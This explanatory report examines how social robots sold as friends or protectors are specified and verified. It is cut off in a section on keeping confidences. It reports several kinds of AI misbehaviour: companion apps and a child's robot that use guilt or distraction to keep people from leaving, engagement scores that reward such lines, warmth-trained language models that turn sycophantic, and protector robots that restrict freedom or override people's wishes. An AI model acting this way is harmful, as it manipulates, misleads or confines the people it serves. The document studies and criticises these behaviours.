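# Specifying and verifying the values of social robots given roles such as friend or protector

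## What it means to give a robot a role and a set of values

A social robot is designed to interact with people socially, by talking with them, keeping them company, teaching them or helping to look after them. Unlike a chatbot or an on-screen character, it has a body, and it works in places such as homes, schools and care homes. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro, 2019) adopts an older list of six abilities and counts a robot as social if it has at least one: communicating through speech or through lights, movement and sound; expressing emotion or perceiving it in people; having a distinctive personality; modelling social aspects of people; learning social skills; or establishing and maintaining social relationships. A tabletop device that turns towards its owner, greets her and asks after her sister has several of these abilities,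 while a vacuum cleaner that maps the living room has none.

Makers often describe what a social robot is for by naming a role, such as friend, butler or protector. A role is a social position that carries expectations about how its holder will act and towards whom. If a man hears that the new robot in his mother's flat is her "companion", he knows roughly what to expect from it. But the engineer who programs the robot can't work out from the name whether it should wake her from a nap when her tablets are due, or whether it may tell her son if she complains about him, and the robot will have to do something in both cases.

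### Values, norms and specifications

A *value* is something that the robot's conduct should respect or promote. One example is privacy, which in a household might cover the bathroom, letters on the kitchen table and phone calls. A *norm* applies a value to a kind of situation. For example, the robot stays out of the bathroom while somebody is using it. A human guest could follow that norm as stated, but an engineer needs a *specification*, a statement of intended behaviour exact enough to check the robot's behaviour against. The specification might require the robot to stay at least one metre from the bathroom door while the door sensor reads "closed", unless a person inside calls its name.

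The engineer can then make two different checks. *Verification* checks whether the robot meets its specification, by proof, by testing or by monitoring the robot in use. For example, the engineer could close the bathroom door two hundred times and measure where the robot stops. *Validation* checks whether the specification captures what people actually want, so the engineer has to talk to the resident. She might like the rule in general but want the robot to come and knock if she has been in the bathroom for an hour without making a sound. The rule would then need rewriting, even though the robot had passed all two hundred tests.

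WTOP News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting in the home of Brian and Brenda Marquis in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian is 59 and has dementia and a brain injury. The couple call the robot Robbie, and its care protocol is posted on the wall. The protocol includes exercise instructions, reminders for meals, medicine and the evening routine, and washing prompts that start only after Brian has gone into the bathroom. Anyone in the home can compare what the robot does with this specification. Brenda describes a broader role when she talks about going out to play mahjong: "Robbie's gonna take care of him." Taking care of Brian involves a good deal that no list of reminders covers.

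### From the name of a role to evidence about a robot

A maker who wants to get from a role to a robot that people can reasonably trust has to go through a chain of steps:

role name → intended values → rules or objective → behaviour → evidence

The maker can lose something at each step, including the step from the name to the values. "Friend" suggests values such as loyalty, honesty, good company and respect for the other person's wishes. A design team may keep some of these and drop others without recording the choice, and may never decide which takes priority when two conflict. The choice of values also depends heavily on whom the team asks. A daughter who pays for the robot may be thinking of her mother's safety, while the mother is thinking about who will hear about her bad days.

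Designers then have to turn values into rules or into an objective, a quantity that a learning system tries to maximize. Rules cover the situations that people thought of when writing them. An objective has to be measurable, so a robot meant to be a friend may end up maximizing minutes of conversation. Even a rule that works can stop a robot from doing things the household wants. Owners of NEO, a humanoid home robot from 1X, can mark rooms such as the bathroom as forbidden, which protects their privacy when a remote 1X employee is looking through the robot's cameras. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report from smartmania.cz, notes that the robot then never enters the room, so it cannot clean there either. The rule would also keep it from reaching someone who had slipped in the shower.

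A robot relies on sensors, software and motors to turn rules into behaviour. A rule about falls works only as well as the robot can distinguish someone who has fallen from someone lying on the carpet to do back exercises. More intelligent software helps the robot make that distinction, but it doesn't supply a value that the designers left out. Baraka and colleagues define a social robot's intelligence as the ability to choose the behaviour most likely to satisfy its goals in changing and uncertain conditions. By that definition, making a robot more intelligent makes it better at reaching its goals, even if they were badly chosen.

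Evidence never covers all of a robot's conduct. It may come from laboratory trials, a proof about a simplified model, or a month of logs from one flat. Occasionally it isn't about the robot's own behavior at all. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that when The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO in October 2025, a human operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything the robot did. A buyer can learn from such a demonstration how the robot's hands and joints perform, but not what the robot would do without an operator.

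The two kinds of check apply to different parts of this chain. Verification compares the robot's behaviour with its specification, so it can expose a faulty sensor or a programming error. Even thorough verification will not find a value that was lost before the specification was written. To find that, somebody has to ask the people who live with the robot what they had expected.

### Which roles people want, and how researchers classify them

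Researchers have asked people about those expectations since at least 2005, when Dautenhahn, Woods and colleagues reported the answers of 28 adults in *What is a Robot Companion*. The participants, 14 men and 14 women, were students, academics or researchers from the University of Hertfordshire. Each first took part in trials with a PeopleBot, a human-sized, rather mechanical-looking robot, in a room set up as a living room. They then filled in a questionnaire about a future robot companion for the home, answering yes or no for each role.

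Assistant was the most popular role, at 79%, followed by machine or appliance at 71% and servant at 46%. Fewer than 18% (at most five of the 28 participants) wanted a friend or a "mate", and none of the older participants wanted a friend. Asked about tasks, nearly everyone (96%) wanted the robot to vacuum, and more than half would have let it guard the house, but only three wanted it to look after children. So the participants were comfortable with a robot protecting a building but wary of one taking charge of a person, and the word "protector" covers both.

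Dautenhahn and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because friendship and childcare are the roles for which it is hardest to specify actions in advance. This is their own interpretation, since the questionnaire did not ask participants about it. Two of the answers do show the difficulty, though. All the participants wanted the robot to be considerate, and 86% wanted it to be highly considerate. They agreed on this value but split almost evenly on the norm for helping, with 37% preferring a robot that tries to find out whether they need help and 41% preferring one that waits quietly.

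The percentages are weak evidence about today's buyers. The participants were volunteers from one university and none was over 55, so the study has no data from the older people to whom makers now market many companion robots. The robot they met was also from 2005, long before a machine could hold a passable conversation.

Later work has tried to organize the roles instead of counting votes for them. Baraka and colleagues first distinguish two kinds of role. An activity role, such as teacher, cook or therapist, comes from the task, and the list of these roles grows whenever somebody finds a new use for robots. A relational role is the robot's position in relation to the person. Earlier lists had mixed the two kinds or had described the person's role instead of the robot's. One list of the person's roles included supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer and bystander. Another earlier list, by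 the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, distinguished robots as tools, as extensions of the body, as avatars for someone far away and as sociable partners.

Their own classification has six relational roles, each of which they express from the point of view of "you", the human:

| Relational role | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| For you | Serves some use in a task, as a tool or servant does |
| As you | Stands in for a person who operates it, for example at a distance |
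| With you | Works alongside you towards common goals, or keeps you company |
| As if you | Imitates human social or psychological traits, mostly for research |
| Around you | Shares your space without necessarily collaborating with you |
| As part of you | Extends your body, as an exoskeleton does |

Companionship belongs under "with you", so "friend" fits there. "Protector" is harder to place. Protection seems to be something the robot does for you, but a servant does as it is told, and people sometimes expect a protector to act against the wishes of the person it protects. The six roles can also overlap. An office robot may deliver post for the staff while moving around them in the corridor, and in that example the roles are compatible. The classification describes such combinations, but it was not meant for determining which role should prevail when a robot has two roles towards the same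 person and they require opposite actions.

### Companion and home robots in 2026

Makers use the word "companion" for quite different machines. Robohub's *Robot companions are coming into our homes* (2016) defined a companion robot as one that provides useful assistance in a socially acceptable manner. ECOVACS (2026), a company known for robot vacuum cleaners, uses the word for something much closer to a friend. In May it launched LilMilo, a warm, furry device with five personality types that adapts to the people around it. The company presents it as a complement to real relationships rather than a replacement. Realbotix is taking reservations for an $11,950 tabletop humanoid for companionship, education and wellness, with delivery in the second half of 2027.

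Colin Angle, who used to run the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has shown a prototype of the Familiar, a bulldog-sized robot pet intended partly for retired people. In WTOP News' *Roomba pioneer aims to crack the household market again* (2026), he explains that his team avoided the shape of a human, a dog or a cat because people have preconceptions about each. A robot's body can therefore raise expectations, much as the name of its role does.

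Other robots are meant mainly for physical tasks. Robbie, the Marquis household's robot, is a Stretch 4, which sells for nearly $30,000 and can hold out a water bottle so that a person can drink through a straw. 1X's NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X (2026) announced full-scale production in April and planned its first customer deliveries for this year. According to smartmania.cz, the first NEOs will manage only basic chores alone, and a 1X employee will guide them remotely through unfamiliar ones in sessions that the owner has to schedule. WTOP News reports that humanoids are still far from useful in most homes, and that one could trip and injure a person with limited mobility.

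### A fall, and an instruction to call nobody

Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot as both a friend and a protector, and an older woman who lives alone has one. She falls but is conscious, and she tells the robot not to call anyone.

If a woman falls at home and asks her robot not to tell anyone, the role of friend or protector could support either calling for help or keeping quiet. A friend might do as she asks, because it is her home and her body, and because a friend does not go behind her back. But many people would also say that a good friend argues with her, or rings her sister anyway and puts up with her anger afterwards. A protector might call an ambulance so that the crew can check for a serious injury she has not noticed. Yet she may be trying to avoid a hospital stay that she dreads, or relatives who will use the fall as a reason to move her out of her home, and a protector might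 be expected to guard her against those as well.

When a woman falls and tells her robot not to call for help, its designers must already have decided what it should do, because a robot that does nothing has in effect obeyed her. If they wrote "follow her instructions", it won't call, but if they wrote "get help after any fall", it will. Either version could pass verification, and she, her daughter and the maker might still disagree about whether it was the right one.

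People who work on this problem disagree about where the answer should come from. Some would take the values from the people the robot affects, starting with the woman and those who care for her. Some engineers write explicit rules, including rules for emergency calls, and try to prove that the robot's software follows them. Others have the robot learn values from people's choices and judgements. A more recent approach is to write a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language for the AI model that directs the robot. Some critics reject the role itself and think no one should be selling her a machine as a friend or protector.

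## "Friend" as a goal: what a designer can mean and what a system may pursue

A company that sells a robot as a friend could mean any of three things. It could mean *mutual friendship*, in which the robot and its owner care about each other. It could also mean that the robot behaves as a friend would, whatever goes on inside it, or that it serves its owner's welfare, including her friendships with other people. The company can leave the meaning vague in a brochure, but an engineer testing whether the robot works needs to know which one is intended, because each calls for a different test.

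### What would count as success

Philosophers who follow Aristotle usually say that friendship requires goodwill on both sides and that both parties must acknowledge it. A robot's owner can report only her own goodwill. The maker would also need evidence that the robot wishes her well, and there is no agreed test for that, so engineers can't currently verify mutual friendship. The robot telling her that it missed her isn't enough, because a scriptwriter may have written the line in advance. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever meet these conditions.

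Some philosophers who think that today's machines cannot reciprocate have proposed a more modest aim, *as-if friendship*. The machine should mimic enough aspects of real friendship, such as well-wishing, helpfulness and empathy, while its owner still knows that it is a machine. They also want it to set limits and object to bad behaviour, partly because people who get used to ordering a compliant machine about may start to treat other people the same way.

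To test a robot against this aim, a team could write a few hundred situations and ask people whether the robot did what a good friend would have done in each. The result would depend heavily on which aspects of friendship the team chose to include. Under the proposal, the robot should object when its owner lies on social media, but it doesn't have to confront an owner who drinks too much, though a real friend might have to.

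A robot that serves its owner's welfare succeeds if her life goes better with it than it would have gone without it. To judge this, the team has to find out how lonely she is after six months, how often she sees people, and whether she still wants the robot in the house. The team also needs a comparison group, perhaps similar people who are still waiting for their robot. A dull robot that reminds her about choir practice and books her lift could do better than a charming one that makes evenings at home so pleasant that she gives up the choir. HRI Value Compass' *Connectedness*, part of an online guide to values in human-robot interaction, reports that focus-group participants wanted a robot to support people, not replace them.

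### What makers say their robots are for

Makers' statements often fit more than one of these meanings. Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet*, quotes two of the makers of the Familiar, the robot pet that Colin Angle unveiled in May. Angle speaks of "machines that can build and sustain human connection", which could describe mutual friendship or as-if friendship. Ira Renfrew, a co-founder, says the honest measure of success is whether you end up "more connected to your life, not more attached to the machine". This goal fits service to welfare, and Renfrew explicitly rejects measuring success by time spent with the robot.

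Miko, an Indian company, makes small wheeled robots for children. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), says the company's product page described the Miko 3 as "built to be your new best friend". The Canadian radio station CKOM quotes a slogan from the company's website, "Artificial Intelligence. Genuine friendship." If "genuine" is meant literally, the company is promising mutual friendship. But Ritvik Sharma, its senior vice president of growth, told reporters that the robot encourages children to spend more time with their friends, peers and families. His claim is about the child's welfare, and a parent could check it by watching who the child plays with.

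FoloToy's talking teddy bear, Kumma, introduces itself as "your best AI friend". The word "AI" brings the claim closer to as-if friendship, but a parent still can't tell from the phrase whether the bear will ever disagree with a child.

### How a score takes the place of the goal

A development team can't measure friendship directly, but it can record how long the owner talks to the robot, how often she comes back and how she rates the conversation. These are reasonable signs to start with, since people tend to spend time with companions they like. So the team builds a score from one or two of them and uses it as a proxy for friendship.

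Engineers might then tune the software by trying two versions in different homes and keeping whichever scores higher, or by using a learning system that adjusts its own behaviour to raise the score. After many rounds, the behaviour that remains is whatever raised the score. Some of it will be good company, but an appeal to stay a little longer also adds minutes, and agreeing with everything the owner believes can also improve her rating. The procedure can't distinguish these from good company because it compares only scores. People often call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good measure once somebody makes it the target.

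Suppose a retired woman called Edith has a companion robot. Each day's score is the number of minutes she talks to it plus ten times her evening rating, which runs from one to five. On some afternoons she spends an hour with her neighbour, and she would otherwise have spent 25 minutes of that hour talking to the robot.

| Edith's afternoon | Minutes of talk | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays at home | 70 | 4 | 110 |
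| She goes next door and the robot says goodbye | 45 | 4 | 85 |
| She goes next door after the robot delays her by five minutes | 50 | 4 | 90 |

The visit lowers the robot's score by 25 points, although Edith would probably prefer the day with the visit. The team compares two replies to "I'm just popping next door." One version of the robot tells her to have a lovely time, and she always goes, so those days score 85. The other says, "Oh, but we haven't finished the crossword." Two times out of ten she stays at home, which scores 110, and the other eight times she lingers for five minutes to be polite before going, which scores 90. The average is 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 90 = 94, so the team keeps the crossword line, even though nobody has written any code about the neighbour.

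The rating can have the same effect. One evening Edith comes home upset because the neighbour forgot her birthday. If the robot agrees that this was thoughtless, she gives it a five. If it suggests that the neighbour has had a difficult month, she gives it a three. Agreeing therefore scores twenty points more, and if Edith stays away from the neighbour the following week, the minutes go up too.

### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

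Real products contain lines much like the one about the crossword. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what apps sold for friendship, romance or emotional support do at the end of a conversation. They first checked whether people say goodbye to software. In three sets of chat logs, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

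The researchers then held 200 conversations with each of six apps, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the user's side. After four exchanges they sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two coders classified the app's reply as manipulative if it used one of six tactics, including suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, complaining of neglect, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing the user being physically held back. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average without Flourish. With Flourish, the average is about 31%.

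Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and had neither advertisements nor paid extras at the time. This is only weak evidence that how a company earns money affects how its app handles goodbyes, because Flourish is a single app, and Chai, which does carry advertisements, had the lowest share of the other five. The audit also can't show why the apps replied as they did. A company may have tuned its app for longer sessions, or the language model may have learned clingy dialogue from fiction.

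An experiment with 1,161 adults gives firmer evidence that these replies raise engagement, or how much people use a product. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When Jessie replied that there was one more thing to say before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. People stayed for 42 seconds even after Jessie said "I exist solely for you, remember?" and pleaded with them not to leave. All five manipulative replies led people to stay longer and write more messages and words than the neutral reply did.

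Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but found no link with enjoyment or guilt. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. In a repeat with 1,160 people, enjoyment after a 15-minute chat was 57 out of 100 with the "one more thing" reply and 58 without it. The reply worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so its effect didn't depend on a long attachment.

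In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and said how they would react. Pleading and physical restraint made them more inclined to stop using the app. The "one more thing" reply did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that relied on cancellations to find bad behaviour could therefore remove the pleading and restraint but keep the most effective reply. The experiments were single paid sessions with an unfamiliar chatbot, so they can't show how such lines affect someone who hears them every evening for a year.

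### Warmth, accuracy and agreement

A system can become too agreeable even if nobody tunes it for ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer. They took real conversations between people and AI models, rewrote the models' replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content, and trained each model on the new versions. Their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the size of the training set, 3,667 pairs of messages, and explains their measure of warmth, which scores text by how much more likely it is to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said".

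The researchers then asked the original and the warm models questions with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got 4% to 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, and the gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. This tendency to go along with a user's mistaken views is called *sycophancy*. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the example of the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models confirm that this is a hoax, but a warmer one may call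 coughing an interesting response.

Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that did worse on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in other ways. Instructing a model to be warm, without training, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

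Their explanation is that warm human writing also tends to avoid contradicting people, so a model that learns the warmth picks up some of the avoidance. A designer who wants as-if friendship and asks for a friendly manner may therefore get a friend's politeness without the honesty. A general test of the model's abilities may not reveal this problem, so the team would have to test what the robot tells someone who is both sad and mistaken. All five models date from 2024, and the results don't establish how badly a newer model would be affected.

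Both studies tested text systems, not robots. A robot can also respond to a goodbye with its face and body, and neither study measured whether that makes leaving harder.

### A robot sold as a child's best friend

The Miko 3, a $199 AI toy with a screen for a face, is a physical example of this. Miko markets it for ages five to ten, and the box includes a card addressed "Dear best buddy". Murray and colleagues bought a Miko 3 and three other AI toys. Among other things, they tried to stop playing with the Miko 3.

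When a tester asked, "Can I go now?", the robot made a scared face, held its hands to its face, rocked from side to side and suggested another activity. When asked how it would feel if the tester left, it said it would be very sad. When a tester said, "I want to play with my friends," it started a nursery-rhyme video. At other times it accepted a goodbye and said it would be there later. It also gave children a daily bonus of "gems" for playing, which they could exchange for digital stickers.

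Murray and colleagues present these replies as a sample, not as a measure of how often they occur, and say it is unclear whether anyone intended the video to keep children playing. It may have been a fault, because the same robot sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a shooting game. Still, a designer who wanted a child to have human friends would presumably want the robot to end the session when the child says "I want to play with my friends."

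In January 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn brought a Miko robot to a Senate committee hearing and objected to lines such as "please don't go!", as Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports. The company told its critics that its robots encourage contact with friends and family and that it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI. Education Week also quotes an expert who worries that such a toy doesn't say no or see things differently, as real friends do, and doesn't require a child to repair the relationship after a mistake.

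FoloToy made a more concrete change after the same round of tests, in which its bear Kumma had told testers where to find knives and discussed sex in detail. The company temporarily stopped all sales, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Unsafe Toys*, and changed the toy after an internal safety audit, according to The National (2025). After the bear went back on sale, the consumer group retested it and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. These changes fixed faults that a tester can list, but they don't settle whether a toy should introduce itself to a small child as a best friend. Kumma had readily accepted testers' goodbyes even before the changes.

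Many parents seem to object to the role itself. In a poll cited by Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that advises families on media, 22% of parents wanted AI toys to be companions and 56% explicitly did not. For the 56%, a toy that performed perfectly as a companion would still fail validation.

### What designers can do, and whether it works

The simplest repair is to specify that once the user says she is leaving, the robot's next reply must contain no question, no new offer and nothing about the robot's feelings. A team could verify this by sending two hundred farewells and reading the replies, much as De Freitas and colleagues audited the apps. Flourish's score of zero shows that a companion app can avoid manipulative farewells. But if the team keeps tuning the software to increase the time users spend talking, it may start to prolong conversations in some other way,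 such as by beginning a long story just before Edith usually leaves.

A daily limit on use caps the damage from a bad proxy but doesn't replace the proxy, because the robot can still compete for every minute the limit allows. Curio, which makes a talking toy rocket, leaves such choices largely to families. NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* quotes the company's advice that parents monitor conversations and choose their own controls. An adult who lives alone has nobody to monitor her conversations or choose controls for her, and may not want anybody to.

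There is some evidence that short sessions can still do good. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work as showing that conversations with AI companions can relieve loneliness. In part of that work, 314 people talked with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Fifteen minutes was only the length of a session, however, so this doesn't show that a limit is better than none.

Other designers want the robot to direct people towards the rest of their lives. If an owner has been settled and disengaged for a long time, the Familiar is meant to come over and invite her to move around, go outside or engage with the robot itself. The last suggestion doesn't lead her away from the machine, and a team that tuned for engagement would find it the most rewarding. Common Sense Media argues that a better AI toy would have to add to human interaction and avoid fostering emotional dependence,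 and says that current products fail to do so. Counting a robot's prompts wouldn't prove much, because a robot could suggest ten times a day that Edith ring her sister and Edith could ignore it every time.

The remaining option is to measure welfare directly. Edith's team could ask her every month how lonely she has felt, whom she has seen and whether she wants the robot to behave differently. But tuning needs many scores quickly, and her answers would arrive slowly and depend on much besides the robot, such as the weather and her hip. The team might therefore keep using minutes from day to day but reject any version that raises them while her contact with other people falls. It would also need to be careful about making visits the new target, because a robot rewarded for every hour she spent next door might keep sending her to a neighbour she no longer liked.

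Renfrew's measure for the Familiar is of this kind, and he says the company has no business model that profits from the time owners spend with the robot. If the company keeps to that, it will have less reason to tune the robot for engagement than an app that sells advertisements. The company expects to start selling the robot in 2027, so there will be no evidence before then of how ordinary buyers' lives change with one.

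## "Protector" as a goal: harm, freedom and conflicting duties

A protector robot that did nothing except reduce falls, burns and trips to hospital could make its owner miserable, as two science fiction writers saw in the 1940s. Protection still seems an easier goal for engineers than friendship, which is hard to measure, because they can count these events and almost everyone would like fewer of them.

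Isaac Asimov introduced his Three Laws of Robotics in the story "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. A robot could obey a simple ban on injuring people by standing still, but the inaction clause requires it to look out for harm from any source and prevent it, even if people order it to stop, because the First Law outranks the Second.

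Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) depicts such a duty taken to an extreme. An inventor who wants to prevent war builds humanoid robots whose directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". The robots take over every task that might hurt someone, and soon forbid people to drive or handle sharp tools. They also treat unhappiness as a harm and use brain surgery to remove it. At the end, the main character sits with his hands folded because the robots have left him nothing else to do.

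### What the word leaves open

Both authors' robots work properly, but they carry out a duty whose limits nobody has specified. A maker who sells a protector robot today would have to settle at least five of those limits.

| What the maker has to settle | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the robot protects | Its owner | Everyone in the flat, including a visitor the owner is threatening |
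| From what | Physical injury | Also fraud, loneliness or embarrassment |
| At whose cost | The robot's, if it breaks while catching someone | The owner's, if she loses some freedom |
| By what means | Warning her and calling for help | Locking the door or holding her arm |
| When the duty ends | When she tells it to stop | When a relative or doctor agrees that she is safe |

A wider duty to protect calls for more intrusive means. A robot that protects its owner from fraud as well as falls, for example, may have to listen to her phone calls. Even basic protection involves a lot of watching, because a robot can't respond to a fall it hasn't detected. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, argue that social robots threaten privacy and security more than ordinary smart-home devices do, partly because they collect so much data and can act on their surroundings. A robot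 that guards its owner against falls or fraud can therefore put her privacy and security at risk.

### What a robot does if it counts only harm

Suppose an older woman wants to go for a walk that would give her 1 unit of benefit. She has a 1 in 500 chance of falling, and a fall would do her 100 units of harm on the same scale. The expected harm, which is the probability of a fall multiplied by the harm it would do, is 0.2 units.

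| What the robot counts | Staying in | Going out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only, with a fall at 100 | 0 | −0.2 | It blocks the walk |
| Harm and the value of the walk, with a fall at 100 | 0 | +0.8 | It allows the walk |
| Harm and the value of the walk, with a fall at 1,000 | 0 | −1 | It blocks the walk |

The harm-only robot would block the walk however small the risk. If the chance of a fall were one in five million, going out would score −0.00002, which is still less than zero. The robot would also restrict use of the stairs, the bath and the bread knife, because every activity carries some risk and nothing in this objective can outweigh it. Each new restriction therefore improves the robot's score. Better sensors would make the robot more restrictive, because it would detect dangers it had previously missed.

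Staying in also harms her, since her legs get weaker and she sees fewer people. A robot that counted these harms would let her out more often, but somebody would still have to decide how many weeks of weaker legs are as bad as one broken hip. Adding unhappiness to the list of harms doesn't remove the problem either, because a robot could reduce unhappiness by surgery, as Williamson's robots did.

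In the third row of the table, the robot takes her enjoyment into account and still keeps her indoors. With these numbers, its decision changes when the penalty for a fall passes 500. Nobody has measured whether a fall is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a walk is good, and the people involved have reasons to disagree. A maker that expects lawsuits over falls, but none over missed walks, may choose 1,000. The woman may choose 100, or say that the walk is worth 5 because she meets her friends on it.

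The description of the risk could also affect their answers. A 1 in 500 chance of falling sounds small, but if she takes the same walk every day for a year, she has about a 52% chance of falling at least once. A daughter who hears the second figure may want the robot to give falls much more weight. Verification can't show which weight to choose, because a robot that calculates correctly will pass with either.

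Sometimes a better option makes the disagreement unimportant. If the robot could walk beside her and reduce the risk to 1 in 2,000, going out would score +0.95 with the lower weight and +0.5 with the higher one, so she could go out under either weight. But she might hate having a robot next to her in the park, which would make the walk worth less than 1.

### A robot that steps in to prevent harm

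Engineers have built simple robots that act on a duty to protect. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a *consequence engine*, a simulator that predicts how each possible action would affect the robot and others nearby. Every half second, it could simulate about 30 actions, each ten seconds into the future.

Winfield and his co-authors explain the idea with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. The engine rates the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still or turns left, it is safe but the person falls in, so the ratings are 0 for the robot and 10 for her. If it carries on, they both fall in. If it turns right, it bumps into her at low speed before she reaches the hole, which rates 4 for each of them. When the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it chooses an action that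 is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for her, which here is the collision. Winfield's team points out that this rule closely matches Asimov's First Law.

In the experiment, a second robot stood in for the person. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square in an arena roughly two metres across. The second robot could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. In every run, the first robot left its route and moved into the second robot's path, and the second robot's collision avoidance turned it aside. The first robot then went on to its destination.

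So a robot can predict and prevent harm to somebody else in real time, at least under favourable conditions. A motion-tracking system supplied the positions of both robots, a laptop ran the simulations, and the programmers had entered the location of the hole in advance. The engine also modelled the second robot as continuing in a straight line, whereas a person might stop or step round the robot trying to protect her.

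Like the harm-only robot in the walk example, the rule ignores where the person wanted to go and compares only how dangerous the outcomes are for her. If the engine rated her walk at 0.2 and staying in at 0, the rule would keep her in. Robohub explains that the designer has to decide what counts as "bad" for a consequence engine, which might be anything that is unsafe, breaks an ethical rule or violates a safety standard. The engine then blocks actions it rates as bad. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* quotes an assessment that such a robot can attend to "one kind of moral consideration", which is a weaker claim than that it can choose the right action overall.

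### Two people in danger at once

The researchers then added a third robot, so that two stand-ins for people were heading for the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs, the protecting robot saved one of them 16 times and both three times. In the other 14 runs it saved neither, although it had time to save one.

Winfield (2014) writes in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that in videos of these failures the robot started towards one of the others, turned towards the second almost at once, and lost the time it needed to reach either. The engine started again from scratch every half second without keeping track of which robot it had set out to help, so a small change in position could reverse the choice. Many of the successes came from luck, because the robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, and the engine sometimes detected the danger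 to one of them first.

Asimov imagined something similar in "Runaround". *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells the story, in which a robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch fuel from a place that is dangerous to it. The robot circles the fuel because the order and the danger balance each other. It breaks out of the loop only when a man deliberately puts himself in danger, which triggers the First Law.

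A reader of Winfield's blog suggested a remedy from one of Asimov's later novels, in which a robot faced with two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to its choice. That would probably have prevented most of the 14 failures, because the robot would have had time to complete one rescue. But few parents would want a robot to choose at random between a toddler reaching for a hot pan and a grandfather who has stumbled on the bottom stair. Winfield and colleagues chose not to program a preference for one of the two robots, because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one.

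### When people trust a protector too much

A robot protector's mistakes would matter less if people ignored its bad advice. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether they do. Each participant first followed a guide robot to a room, and the robot did this badly for half of them. Then, in a mock emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm, the robot directed the participant to an exit, though they could also leave the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not go back the way they had come.

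These people were in an unfamiliar building, and some may have guessed that the fire wasn't real. The experiment can't show what a woman would do in her own kitchen with a robot she has had for two years. She might trust it less because she has seen it get stuck on the rug, or more because she has got used to doing what it suggests. *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024), a talk by one of the study's co-authors, again reported that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't.

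The name of the role may add to the problem. In a press release about the evacuation study, *In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016), Robinette asks whether people would leave their babies with a robot with a sign reading "child-care robot". The experiment didn't test this, but a maker who sells a robot as a "protector" is asking buyers for that kind of trust before they have seen the robot do anything.

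Overtrust makes it risky to treat the owner as the final safeguard. A team may let its robot recommend staying indoors on icy days because the woman is free to ignore the advice. If she rarely ignores it, the advice restricts her much as a locked door would. Trust can also lead her to take more risks. She might climb on a chair to change a light bulb because the robot is beside her, even though it can't catch her.

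### Keeping a confidence or reporting it

A robot that is both friend and protector needs a way to handle secrets. Suppose a 14-year-old boy tells the family robot that older pupils hit him on the way home, and asks it not to tell his parents. Most friends his age would keep quiet, at least for a while, but a protector would tell an adult who could stop the bullying.

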